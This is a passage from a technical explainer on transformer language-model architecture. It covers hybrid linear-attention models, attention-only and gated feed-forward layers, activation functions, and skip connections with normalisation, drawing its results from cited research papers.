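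The savings are small for short texts and large for long ones. The KDA hybrid processed prompts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens at about the same speed as full attention, but processed a million tokens 2.9 times as fast. Zhang and colleagues report that at that length it used up to 75 per cent less memory for keys and values and generated up to 6 times as many tokens per second. The increase in tokens per second can exceed the fourfold reduction in memory because the freed memory lets the chip serve more users at once.

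Merrill and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter Olmo Hybrid with Olmo 3, an earlier model also from the Allen Institute for AI. Three-quarters of Olmo 3's layers used sliding-window attention, in which a token attends only to the latest 4,096 tokens. Olmo Hybrid replaced those layers with Gated DeltaNet, so the comparison is between two kinds of layer that both need less compute than full attention. The hybrid reached the same loss with 35 per cent fewer training tokens. When both models' context was extended by the same method, the hybrid scored 76.9 on RULER at 64,000 tokens, against 70.9 for Olmo 3, but 92.8 against 95.8 at 4,000. Each Gated DeltaNet layer needs about 1 MiB of memory, compared with 16 MiB for a sliding-window layer.

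In models with 60 million to a billion parameters, Merrill and colleagues found no statistically clear difference in scaling exponents between hybrids and transformers. They modelled the part of the loss that falls with more training tokens *D* as B/D^0.22, where *B* was 83.7 for hybrids and 94.9 for transformers. A transformer would need (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22), or about 1.8, times as many tokens as a hybrid to reduce this part of the loss to the same size. Using a hybrid therefore seems to reduce the number of tokens needed by a constant factor. The size of the benefit in large models is less certain. At 10^22 FLOPs, the hybrid's projected loss is 0.042 nats lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher.

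Gated DeltaNet without attention had the lowest fitted loss at small sizes, so average loss is a poor indicator of the recall problem. On this evidence, a model needs full attention mainly to find details in a long text, and only in some layers.

### What developers use

Many of the largest open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are now hybrids. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) gives the layer counts for Qwen3.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, gives them for Moonshot's two latest large models, and Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, for a model from another Chinese developer that uses no linear layers:

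| Model | Linear layers | Other attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 45 Gated DeltaNet | 15 full |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 69 KDA | 24 full |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 69 KDA | 24 sparse |
| MiniMax M2 (October 2025) | none | 62 full |

AliceAI, with 80 billion parameters, also has three KDA layers for each full-attention layer. NVIDIA's Nemotron-H uses full attention in a smaller share of its layers and at less regular intervals. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) describes a similar layout in the newer Nemotron 3 Nano, with a few full-attention layers among its recurrent ones.

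K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and a context of a million tokens, so hybrids are no longer limited to small experiments. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) estimates that K3 scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, K2. That gain also reflects changes to the feed-forward layers, the skip connections and the training data, so it doesn't measure the benefit of KDA alone.

### Why MiniMax returned to full attention

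In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, Sun, who led M2's pretraining, explains why MiniMax gave up the hybrid design of its earlier model, MiniMax-Text-01. That model combined full attention with Lightning Attention, a simpler linear layer without the delta rule. The hybrid matched full attention on the standard tests of the time, but at larger scale it had clear weaknesses in multi-step reasoning. MiniMax designed a test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until the gap seemed to close. Sun didn't know whether the result would hold for still larger models, or what other weaknesses the tests were missing.

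Sun's other reasons concern engineering. Linear attention in theory takes less computation than full attention once a text reaches a few thousand tokens, but many linear layers were limited by memory bandwidth even during training, and they needed higher numerical precision. They also made it harder to reuse work when several requests begin with the same text. Full attention can reuse the stored keys and values up to the point where two texts diverge, whereas a linear layer needs a saved copy of its recurrent memory from that point.

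MiniMax (2025) published this explanation on 30 October, the same day that Moonshot AI posted *Kimi Linear*. The companies' results don't directly conflict, because they tested different linear layers, and Moonshot has since solved at least some of the engineering problems. It wrote software for reusing KDA's memory between requests and says its service now finds reusable text more than 90 per cent of the time in coding work. Sun's concern about hidden weaknesses is harder to answer, because most published comparisons use the kind of standard tests that MiniMax's hybrid had passed.

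### Attending to a few tokens

Sparse attention keeps the softmax but applies it to only some of the earlier tokens. In K3.1 Pro, as Raschka explains, a small learned component called an indexer selects at most 2,048 positions for each query, or about 0.2 per cent of a million-token text. The model can pick different positions for the next token, so it still has to store information about every position. Sparse attention therefore saves computation and memory traffic, but doesn't by itself shrink the memory as a recurrent layer does. MiniMax has also turned to sparse attention for M2's successor, M3, according to VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism*.

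The ability to pick any position seems important. MiniMax also tried to convert a full-attention model into a sliding-window hybrid by training it further, and the model's performance fell noticeably as texts got longer. Sun attributes this to heads that retrieve information from far back in the text, including induction heads. These retrieval heads form early in pretraining, and later training could hardly change them.

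No layer in K3.1 Pro attends to the whole of a long text. Yet 问舟 (2026) reports in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that the model ranked first among open-weight models, and thirteenth overall, on Agent Arena, a leaderboard based on real users' sessions. A strong model can therefore run without full attention, provided that some layers can still look up any earlier token. But Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro starting from K3, not from scratch, and K3 had full attention in the 24 layers that do this lookup in K3.1 Pro. A model may therefore still need full attention to learn which tokens to look up.

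## What do the feed-forward layers and their activation functions add?

An attention layer looks up information in the text. A feed-forward layer does something similar with the model's own parameters, according to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They write the original two-matrix layer as

FF(x) = f(x Kᵀ) V = Σ_i f(x · k_i) v_i

where *f* is the activation function, *k_i* is row *i* of the first matrix and *v_i* is row *i* of the second. The layer compares the token's vector *x* with every key *k_i*, turns each match into a coefficient, and adds up the values *v_i* multiplied by their coefficients.

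Attention does almost the same, but it computes its keys and values from the text, while a feed-forward layer's keys and values are parameters that stay the same for every text. A feed-forward layer also has no softmax, so its coefficients don't have to sum to one. Suppose *x* is (1, 2), the keys are (1, 0), (1, −1) and (0, 1), and the values are (1, 0), (−3, −3) and (0, 1). The matches are 1, −1 and 2. ReLU turns them into coefficients of 1, 0 and 2, and the output is (1, 2). With softmax instead of ReLU, the output would be about (0.15, 0.60). The ReLU output lies outside the triangle formed by the three values, so an attention head with the same values couldn't produce it.

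In a SwiGLU layer, each value has two keys, one in W_gate and one in W_up, and its coefficient is the product of the two branches' outputs. Each feed-forward layer in Zhao and colleagues' 1.2-billion-parameter model has 5,632 of these key-value memories.

### What the memories contain

Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 keys in each layer. For each of 160 random keys, they retrieved the 25 training passages that gave the key its highest coefficients and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. One key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", one in layer 13 to text that ends partway through a time range, and one in layer 16 to passages about television shows. Lower layers responded mostly to particular wording and upper layers more to topics.

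Geva and colleagues multiplied each value by the unembedding matrix to find the token it makes most likely. From layer 11 upwards, this token increasingly matched the word following the passage that activated the key most strongly, but for at most about 3.5 per cent of keys. The rate expected by chance is 0.0004 per cent, so some memories do store a likely next word, but most don't do so in any obvious way. A typical token also activated between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's memories at once. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the token that the whole layer made most likely was not the top token of any single memory.

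*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also treats the feed-forward layer as a key-value memory and compares it with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that researchers train to find interpretable patterns inside a model.

Finding patterns in a trained layer doesn't prove that the model needs the layer for storage. In the memorisation test by Dong and colleagues, freezing the feed-forward layers at their random starting values cut storage from 2.98 to 1.13 bits per trained parameter, while retrieval from the text stayed at 100 per cent. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a related test on a trained model with 160 million parameters. With its attention weights frozen, the model could still memorise about 40 tokens of a passage that it saw once in every 10,000 examples, 80 per cent as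 many as when all its weights were trainable. The paper concludes that feed-forward layers are strictly necessary for memorising text word for word. But those layers held twice as many weights as the attention layers, and the model already depended on them, so a better test is to train a model without feed-forward layers from the start.

### Spending the parameters on attention instead

Ndubuaku and colleagues did this with models of 6 to 87 million parameters. Their attention-only model is a standard transformer without the feed-forward layers. They trained it on up to 105 billion tokens of SYNTH, a synthetic collection of questions with worked reasoning and answers, and compared it with three standard models:

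| Model | Attention layers | Feed-forward layers | Parameters (millions) | Training FLOPs per token (billions) | Final loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 20 | 0 | 24.1 | 0.40 | 2.069 |
| Standard, equal parameters | 4 | 4 | 24.1 | 0.20 | 2.065 |
| Standard, equal FLOPs | 9 | 9 | 43 | 0.39 | 1.806 |
| Standard, equal depth | 20 | 20 | 87.1 | 0.72 | 1.598 |

The attention-only model is 0.47 nats worse than the standard model at equal depth and 0.26 nats worse at equal FLOPs, but only about 0.006 nats worse at equal parameters. The 0.006 figure comes from two pairs of runs, each with a shared random seed, with gaps of 0.0055 and 0.0054. In a third pair, the standard model became unstable near the end and ended up worse than the attention-only model, so the table omits that run. Two versions of the attention-only model that should train identically differed by 0.0015 nats,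 so the 0.006 gap is probably real, though tiny.

The three results differ because each comparison gives the standard model a different number of parameters. One feed-forward layer in these models has 3.1 million weights, as many as four attention layers. At equal depth, the standard model therefore has five times as many weights outside its embeddings, and its lead of 0.47 nats might come from size alone. (It also has 40 layers in sequence, because "equal depth" here counts blocks.)

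When the two models use the same number of FLOPs, the standard model has 1.8 times as many parameters as the attention-only model. With texts of 2,048 tokens, the two attention steps that involve no weights take roughly 0.25 billion of the attention-only model's 0.40 billion FLOPs per token. All the FLOPs in feed-forward layers involve weights, so a model with these layers can have more parameters for the same amount of computation. Attention-only models would do worse in this comparison on longer texts, and somewhat better if the program skipped the masked pairs of tokens.

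Replacing the four feed-forward layers with 16 more attention layers keeps the number of parameters the same and recovers nearly all of the lost performance. But the attention-only model uses about twice as many FLOPs per token. Both models trained on the same number of tokens, so the standard one reached a slightly lower loss with about half the computation. At this scale, feed-forward layers therefore have a compute-equivalent gain of at least two. They greatly reduce the compute needed for training, but a model can represent this kind of text almost as well without them.

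That conclusion is harder to extend to large models. At equal parameters, the gap shrank from 0.046 nats after 5 billion tokens to 0.019 after 30 billion and 0.006 after 105 billion. By the end, the models had been trained on more than 4,000 tokens per parameter, compared with about 19 for Zhao and colleagues' model. Large models are usually trained on far fewer tokens per parameter than these small ones were, so their gap may be closer to the larger, early one. With the budget fixed at 31.5 billion tokens, the gap stayed near 0.02 nats from 16 to 57 million non-embedding parameters, but nobody has tested whether it stays there at a billion.

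The choice of model shapes may also have favoured the attention-only models. Ndubuaku and colleagues tried them with 8, 20, 32 and 48 layers and found 20 best, but they report no similar search for the standard model, which had only four blocks. The attention-only models also needed normalised queries and keys to train at the chosen learning rate.

### What the attention-only model does worse

Every SYNTH document has a question, a stretch of reasoning and an answer, so Ndubuaku and colleagues could measure the gap separately for each part. Positive numbers mean that the attention-only model is worse:

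| Part of the document | Share of tokens | Gap after 31 billion tokens (nats) | Gap after 105 billion tokens (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 6% | +0.052 | +0.038 |
| Reasoning | 57% | +0.008 | −0.004 |
| Answer | 36% | +0.011 | −0.007 |

When the model predicts a question, it has little earlier text to use, so it has to rely more on what is stored in its parameters. When it predicts the reasoning and the answer, it can reuse information from the question. This fits the view that feed-forward layers act as memory, although nearly all the documents in this sample were also in the training data.

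Ndubuaku and colleagues had predicted that the attention-only model would be furthest behind on the answers to memorisation exercises, but after 105 billion tokens it was ahead even there. Attention layers can evidently store facts too. A measurement of the weights also suggests this. In standard models, the last matrix of the feed-forward layer keeps spreading its effect over more directions for most of training, while in attention-only models the attention output matrix does this instead.

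Ndubuaku and colleagues then revised their explanation and tested it with a new prediction. Web pages contain many facts that a reader can't infer from the preceding text, so the gap there should be larger. Before training on FineWeb-edu, they predicted a gap of 0.02 to 0.05 nats at equal parameters, and they measured 0.040, with losses of 3.013 and 2.973. Switching to web text roughly doubled the gap, based on the fairest comparison, which is the 0.019 nats they measured on SYNTH after a similar number of tokens. This is a single pair of runs, but because they predicted the range in advance, it supports their explanation better than a result explained afterwards would.

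Results on two benchmarks are less consistent. On SciQ, which supplies a passage containing the answer with each science question, the attention-only model scored 74 per cent and the standard model of equal size scored 66. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word, the standard model led by 13.4 per cent to 11.1, but after training on web text, the attention-only model led by 20.3 per cent to 18.1. Whether a test requires stored knowledge seems to depend partly on what the model was trained on.

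### A test with the opposite result

*Attention Is Not All You Need* (Gerber, 2025) also compared models with and without feed-forward layers at about the same number of parameters, and found a much larger gap. The standard model, with 323 million parameters and 24 blocks, had a loss of 3.00 nats on Wikipedia text. Without feed-forward layers, a wider model had a loss of 3.33 and a model with 72 blocks had a loss of 3.51.

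The main difference is probably the training. Gerber's models all used the same learning rate and saw about 130 million tokens of Wikipedia text, less than half a token per parameter. Ndubuaku and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each design, and the gap in their experiments was also largest early in training. Gerber's 72-block model did worse than a 24-block attention-only model with little more than a third as many parameters (loss 3.45), which suggests that the larger model trained badly rather than that it lacked capacity. Gerber also notes that models with fewer linear layers trained less stably and might have needed different settings. Feed-forward layers therefore seem to make a model easier to train quickly, at least with ordinary settings.

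### Not every block needs one

Standard transformers give every block a feed-forward layer of the same width. In *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models*, Ikeda, Yano and colleagues (2025) removed these layers from some blocks and widened the rest to keep the number of parameters the same, which also left the number of FLOPs nearly unchanged. They trained all the models from scratch on FineWeb-Edu.

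Keeping feed-forward layers only in the middle 70 per cent of the blocks gave better results than the standard layout at every size:

| Parameters | Blocks | Average improvement over the standard layout |
|---|---|---|
| 285 million | 12 | 3.78% |
| 570 million | 24 | 1.81% |
| 570 million | 40 | 3.36% |
| 1.2 billion | 40 | 1.29% |

The percentages are relative, so going from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent accuracy counts as an improvement of 1 per cent. At 1.2 billion parameters, perplexity on Wikipedia text fell by 1.1 per cent (a drop in loss of 0.011 nats), and accuracy on factual questions rose by 3.1 per cent. The exact layout is less certain than the average suggests. At 285 million parameters, for example, keeping the layers in the last 90 per cent of the blocks did better.

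Concentrating the feed-forward layers in even fewer blocks usually made the model worse. When only 10 to 30 per cent of the blocks had one, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by between 1.6 and 19 per cent, even though the number of parameters was the same. Ikeda and colleagues suspect that too few blocks were then applying non-linear transformations. If they are right, performance depends on how many blocks have a feed-forward layer as well as on how many parameters those layers hold.

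### How non-linear are trained layers?

In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) measured how much trained models use their non-linearity. For one feed-forward layer at a time, Balogh recorded the inputs and outputs for 10,000 tokens, fitted the matrix that best predicted the outputs from the inputs, and replaced the layer with that matrix.

In GPT-2 Medium, the smallest increase in perplexity from replacing a single layer was only 1.6 per cent, or 0.016 nats, while replacing the last layer raised it by 12.3 per cent. In GPT-2 Large, replacing any one layer raised perplexity by at most 3.7 per cent. The effect varied more between layers in Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. The smallest increase there was 1.9 per cent, but replacing the first layer raised perplexity by 513 per cent, or 1.8 nats, which made the model effectively useless.

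These averages hide large differences between tokens. In layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the median token lost 0.003 nats, but one token in twenty lost 0.45 or more. Balogh couldn't predict from the token itself whether it would need the non-linear layer. Tokens that needed it in one set of articles often didn't in another, so the need seems to depend on context.

The damage also accumulates across layers. Replacing 12 of GPT-2 Medium's 24 feed-forward layers at once raised perplexity by 246 per cent. When Balogh replaced them one by one and let the rest of the model adapt after each step, the first five replacements did not raise perplexity above its original level.

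Balogh goes further and argues that some of the non-linear layers were harmful, because a version with four linear layers and more training beat the original model by 10.2 per cent. But the extra training and the test both used Wikipedia text. After further training, the linear version had improved by 13.5 per cent, while an ordinary model with the same training budget had improved by 14.8 per cent, so the linear layers made the result slightly worse. A version that learned how to mix each linear layer with the original one improved by 17.3 per cent, so giving every block the same amount of non-linearity may not be the best design.

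### Training with linear layers from the start

Balogh acknowledges making layers linear only after training, so finding a nearly linear layer at that point doesn't show that the model could have started with a linear one. Fitting the matrix required the outputs of the trained non-linear layer as targets, which a new model doesn't have. The other layers had also developed alongside non-linear ones and remained non-linear during the test. The layer may also have used its non-linearity early in training to reach a state that a matrix can approximate.

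Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, provide the missing test. In a study of new activation functions, they also trained models with no activation function in any feed-forward layer, leaving the softmax in attention as usual. These are the losses in nats on FineWeb, a collection of web pages:

| Blocks | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (millions) | 91 | 105 | 133 | 148 | 162 |
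| No activation function | 4.21 | 4.05 | 3.94 | 3.91 | 3.89 |
| ReLU | 4.01 | 3.87 | 3.78 | 3.75 | 3.72 |
| GELU | 4.00 | 3.87 | 3.72 | 3.75 | 3.72 |
| Learned function | 4.00 | 3.82 | 3.72 | 3.70 | 3.68 |

The linear models trained without collapsing, but with 12 blocks they were 0.17 nats worse than models with ReLU or GELU. A linear model with 12 blocks did slightly worse than a GELU model with four. Some of this gap may come from lost capacity, since each linear layer's two matrices are equivalent to one smaller matrix.

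The model can therefore learn language with attention and normalisation as its only non-linear steps, as Ndubuaku and colleagues also found. But with the same number of blocks, it does much better if its feed-forward layers are non-linear. The 0.17 nats is also about ten times the smallest increase in loss from replacing a single layer of GPT-2 Medium after training, although the two figures come from different models and texts, and the 0.17 nats is for all the layers.

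### ReLU, GELU, SwiGLU and the rest

Changing the activation function makes much less difference than removing it. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* tested eight versions of the feed-forward layer in a model with 12 encoder and 12 decoder blocks, trained to fill in missing stretches of text. All eight had the same number of parameters and used the same amount of computation. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) repeated several of the comparisons with a model of 223 million parameters.

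In the formulas below, *a* is a number from one of the layer's two branches, and *b* is a number from the other. Φ(*a*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *a*, and σ(*a*) is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ).

| Layer | Formula | Loss in 2020 (nats) | Loss in 2021 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, a) | 1.677 | 1.865 |
| GELU | a Φ(a) | 1.679 | 1.863 |
| SiLU, or Swish | a σ(a) | 1.683 | – |
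| Squared ReLU | max(0, a)² | – | – |
| GLU | σ(a) b | 1.663 | 1.834 |
| Bilinear | a b | 1.648 | – |
| ReGLU | max(0, a) b | 1.645 | 1.832 |
| SwiGLU | a σ(a) b | 1.636 | 1.806 |
| GEGLU | a Φ(a) b | 1.633 | 1.807 |

The final losses of the three layers without gates (ReLU, GELU and SiLU) are within 0.006 nats of one another. Each loss comes from a single run, and shorter runs of the same model typically varied by up to 0.01 nats, so this test can't rank them. Adding a gate to any of the three lowered the loss by 0.03 to 0.05 nats. The bilinear layer, which has a gate but no activation function, also did better than all three ungated layers. Multiplying two branches therefore matters more than the exact shape of the activation function.

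Squared ReLU brings in a multiplication without needing a third matrix. Since max(0, a)² equals max(0, a) · a, it is a ReGLU layer whose two branches use the same matrix. Neither of these papers reports a loss for it, but it comes up again with the tests at 1 to 3 billion parameters.

The advantage of better activation functions tends to shrink during training. In the 2020 test, SwiGLU was 0.053 nats ahead of ReLU after 65,536 steps and 0.041 ahead after 524,288. In the 2021 test, its lead fell from 0.077 to 0.059, and GELU's from 0.025 to 0.002. Between the two measurements in the 2020 test, the ReLU model's loss fell by about 0.11 nats for every doubling of training. At that rate, it would need roughly 30 per cent more steps to match SwiGLU's loss at 524,288 steps, and probably more, since progress slows late in training.

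### Why a gate helps

Shazeer offered no explanation for the success of gated layers and attributed it to "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* proposes that gates speed up training by making examples interfere less with one another.

The argument uses the neural tangent kernel, a table with a row and a column for each training example. Each entry is the dot product of two examples' gradients. When an entry is large, a training step that corrects one example also changes the model's output for the other. Adding a gate to a wide two-layer network multiplies each entry by roughly the similarity of the two inputs, *x_i* · *x_j* / *d*, where *d* is the number of values in an input. This shrinks the entries for dissimilar inputs.

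Suppose that without a gate two examples have the kernel

K = ( 1 0.8 ; 0.8 1 )

and that their inputs have a similarity of 0.3. With a gate, the off-diagonal entries become 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. The speed of training depends on the condition number κ, which is the largest eigenvalue of the kernel divided by the smallest. The eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2 without the gate and 1.24 and 0.76 with it, so κ falls from 9 to 1.6. In the worst case, the loss shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/κ at each step. Reducing it a hundredfold would then take about 40 steps without the gate and 5 with it.

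For *n* random inputs, the paper proves that κ grows as *n*/*d* without a gate and as *n*/*d*² with one. The proof concerns two-layer networks whose parameters barely move from their starting values, which is far from the case in a language model. But the experiments with GPT-2 and an image model agree with its main implication. The gated models reached a given training loss sooner, but at that loss, the gap between their loss on training data and on new data was similar to that of the ungated models.

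### Letting the model learn its activation function

People designed ReLU, GELU and SiLU by hand or chose them from a limited set of formulas, so a better function may exist. Teney and colleagues searched for one by replacing GELU with a curve made of short straight segments with trainable heights. They trained the model's weights on one part of the data and the curve on another, so that the curve wouldn't suit only one set of weights. They then fixed the curve and trained new models from scratch with it.

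The curves that emerged for language look like small waves that rise and fall around zero, unlike the standard functions. On children's stories, they improved accuracy slightly at nearly every model size. Squared ReLU and several other published alternatives did no better. The improvement was largest early in training and then shrank, as it did for SwiGLU.

On FineWeb, the learned function lowered the loss of a 12-block model by 0.04 nats, even though Teney and colleagues had found the function using a model with only two blocks. This improvement is close to the smallest the test can detect, since the GELU model with 10 blocks did 0.03 nats worse than the one with eight. The learned function also nearly tripled the largest model's training time compared with ReLU. A polynomial approximation of the function took only about 4 per cent longer to train than ReLU and kept most of the improvement,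 with a loss of 3.69.

Much larger gains were possible on narrow tasks. For example, models with a learned function trained two to three times as fast as ordinary ones on adding four-digit numbers. But functions learned for one narrow task often made the model worse at others, while functions learned for one kind of ordinary text worked about equally well on other kinds.

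## Are skip connections and normalisation necessary?

Deep models are hard to train without skip connections and normalisation, even though skip connections have no parameters and normalisation has only a few thousand per block. Nearly all of a transformer's parameters are in its attention and feed-forward layers.

### What goes wrong in a deep stack

Zhao and colleagues' 1.2-billion-parameter model has 24 blocks, or 48 layers in sequence. If each layer made a token's vector 10 per cent longer, the vector would end up 97 times as long (1.1^48), and if each made it 10 per cent shorter, only 0.6 per cent of its length would remain. Gradients pass backwards through the same matrices, so they grow or shrink similarly, and the early layers get updates far too large or too small.

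Skip connections make this much less severe. Suppose each layer multiplies its input by 0.02. Without skip connections, 48 such layers would shrink the signal to less than 10^−81 of its original size. With them, each layer multiplies the signal by 1 + 0.02, so all 48 layers together multiply it by about 2.6.

The vectors of different tokens can also become too similar. Suppose a text has two tokens, and each attention layer replaces a token's vector with the plain average of the vectors it can attend to. The first token can attend only to itself, so its vector stays the same. The second token's vector moves halfway towards the first in every layer. After 20 layers, only about a millionth of the difference is left, so the model can hardly distinguish the two positions.

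With a skip connection added and the attention output made a tenth as large, the first token's vector grows by 10 per cent in each layer and the difference between the tokens grows by 5 per cent. After 20 layers, the difference relative to the vector's length is still 39 per cent of its initial value.

### Attention alone makes tokens alike

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention Is Not All You Need: Pure Attention Loses Rank Doubly Exponentially with Depth*, proved that the loss of differences can be much faster than in this example. They studied a stack of attention layers with no skip connections or feed-forward layers. Let *r*₀ measure how far the tokens' vectors are from all being the same vector, and let *r_L* be the same measure after *L* layers. Then

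r_L ≤ c^((3^L − 1)/2) · r₀^(3^L), with c = 4βH / √d_h

where *H* is the number of heads, *d_h* the head width and β an upper limit on the size of the weights. This comes from applying r′ ≤ c · r³ once per layer. If *c* is 1 and the tokens start with *r* = 0.5, the limit falls to 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and 0.000000007 after three. Halving the difference in each layer would take 26 layers to get that far. The decline is doubly exponential because the exponent, 3^L, itself grows exponentially.

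The cube comes from multiplying three small differences. If all the tokens had the same vector, they would have the same query and so the same attention weights. When the vectors differ by a small amount *r*, the part of the scores that varies between queries is a product of two such differences, so the attention weights differ by about *r*². Those weights average values that differ by about *r*, so the outputs differ by about *r*² times *r*, or *r*³.

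The theorem doesn't prove that a deep stack of attention layers can't represent language. It assumes no causal mask. With a mask, tokens average over different sets of vectors even when all the scores are equal, so in the two-token example the difference halves in each layer instead of being cubed. The theorem's bound on the difference is also useful only if the weights are small or the tokens start out similar. With *c* = 1 and a starting *r* of 2, it allows a difference of 134 million after three layers. Large query and key weights could make each token attend almost entirely to itself and so keep its vector.

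Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas then add the missing parts one at a time. With skip connections, the output is a sum over many paths through the network, because information can go through or around each layer. One path goes around every layer and delivers the input unchanged, so some parameter settings keep the tokens as different as they were. Feed-forward layers can slow the collapse by enlarging small differences, but the theorem still allows a doubly exponential decline. Normalisation doesn't help, because rescaling vectors that all point in the same direction doesn't change their direction.

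Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas experimented on BERT and two related text-reading models. When they removed the skip connections, the tokens quickly became alike. But they removed them from finished models without retraining, and they warn that this gives the feed-forward layers inputs unlike any in training. Also, no one builds language models from the bare attention stack in the theorem. The attention-only models that Ndubuaku and colleagues trained, with up to 48 layers, kept both skip connections and normalisation.

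### Moving the skip connection inside attention

If the problem is that attention starts out by averaging tokens together, initialising it differently might solve it. Earlier work trained deep transformers without skip connections this way, but these models learned more slowly. *Simplifying Transformer Blocks* (He and Hofmann, 2023) recovered the lost speed.

They replaced the table of attention weights A with

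αI + βA − γC

where I is the identity matrix, C is the table of weights that attention would have if every score were zero, and α, β and γ are trainable numbers that start at 1. The query matrix starts at zero, so every score is zero, A equals C, and only I remains. Each token therefore begins by attending only to itself, and the model learns to mix tokens from there.

The remaining slowness came from the value and output matrices. Without skip connections, the signal has to pass through all of these matrices in turn. Keeping them close to their starting values restored most of the speed, and fixing them at the identity, which amounts to removing them, worked even better. In a model with 18 blocks trained on computer code, the loss was 1.178 with fixed matrices and 1.194 with trainable ones. (They kept the first layer's value matrix, which helped very slightly.)

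The skip connection around the feed-forward layer was harder to remove. Making the activation function more linear didn't recover the lost training speed, so He and Hofmann ran the attention and feed-forward layers side by side on the same input and added their outputs. The table shows results for BERT-style models, each trained for 24 hours on one consumer GPU. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tests.

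| Block | Parameters (millions) | Training speed | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 120 | 1.00 | 78.9 |
| Standard, layers side by side | 120 | 1.05 | 78.5 |
| No attention skip connection, values or output matrices | 101 | 1.09 | 78.4 |
| The same, side by side, with no skip connections | 101 | 1.16 | 78.3 |
| The same, without normalisation | 101 | 1.20 | – |

The simplified model had about 15 per cent fewer parameters and 16 per cent higher throughput, and its score differed from the standard model's by no more than the variation between runs. In the models trained on code, simplified blocks also matched standard ones when the model had 72 blocks and when it was trained on three times as many tokens.

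Removing normalisation as well made each training step slightly less effective, though faster steps made up for it. The model then became unstable during fine-tuning. For a few texts, its calculations produced invalid numbers, so the table has no score for it.

These models did not really do without a direct path for each token. With the value and output matrices gone, the attention layer's output for token *i* is

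α u_i + β Σ_j A_ij u_j − γ Σ_j C_ij u_j

and the first term, α *u_i*, is the token's own vector passing straight through. It does the work of a skip connection, except that in the versions with normalisation it carries the normalised vector. The experiment therefore shows that a transformer of 100 to 300 million parameters can train without a separate skip connection. It doesn't show that one can train equally fast without any direct path.

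He and Hofmann also mention that a stronger optimiser than Adam had closed a similar gap in training speed for image networks without skip connections. This suggests that networks without skip connections can still represent a good solution, but that it is harder to find in training.

### Wider and more selective skip connections

Recent large models, by contrast, use more elaborate skip connections. In an ordinary transformer, the input to each layer is the token's embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers, each with a weight of one. This sum tends to grow with depth. If the embedding and the outputs of 48 layers all have length 1 and point in unrelated directions, their sum has length √49, or 7.

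Hyper-connections replace the single running vector with several. *mHC-SSM* (2026) gives the update as

x′ = H_res x + H_postᵀ F(H_pre x)

where *x* now holds *n* vectors for each token and F is an attention or feed-forward layer. H_pre combines the *n* vectors into one input for the layer, H_post distributes the output among them, and H_res mixes them with one another. All three are learned. The layer itself takes no more FLOPs than before, but the program has to move *n* times as many numbers through memory, as *mHC* (2025) points out.

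H_res brings back the problem of repeated multiplication. With two vectors and

H_res = ( 1 0.1 ; 0.1 1 )

whatever the vectors have in common grows by 10 per cent per layer, and so 97-fold over 48 layers. Manifold-constrained hyper-connections, or mHC, prevent this by forcing H_res to be doubly stochastic, which means that it has no negative entries and every row and column sums to one. The program does this by rescaling the rows and columns repeatedly, 20 times in the original experiments. A product of doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so no number of layers can make the signal explode.

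The constraint doesn't stop the vectors from becoming alike. If H_res were ( 0.9 0.1 ; 0.1 0.9 ) in every layer, their average would stay the same, but their difference would shrink to 0.002 per cent of its original size after 48 layers. The model can avoid this by learning matrices close to the identity, and each layer also adds new differences to the vectors. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, uses mHC in its V4 models, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

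Attention residuals, which Moonshot AI introduced, let each layer choose among the outputs of earlier layers. *Depth Memory* (2026) writes the input to layer *l* as

a_l = Σ_i α_{l,i} v_i, with α_{l,i} proportional to exp(q_l · RMSNorm(v_i))

where *v*₀ is the token's embedding, the other *v_i* are the outputs of earlier layers, and *q_l* is a learned query that belongs to the layer. It is attention over depth instead of over the text. The weights sum to one, so the input can't be longer than the longest vector that goes into it, whereas an ordinary sum can keep growing.

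*Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) explains that the full version has to keep every earlier layer's output. A block version saves memory by summing the outputs within each group of layers and attending to those sums. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* describes a large model that uses the block version, with four transformer blocks per group. Models with ordinary skip connections also train, so neither hyper-connections nor attention residuals are essential.

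### What normalisation does and where it goes

The two common kinds of normalisation differ in whether they subtract the mean. LayerNorm computes

g ⊙ (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + b

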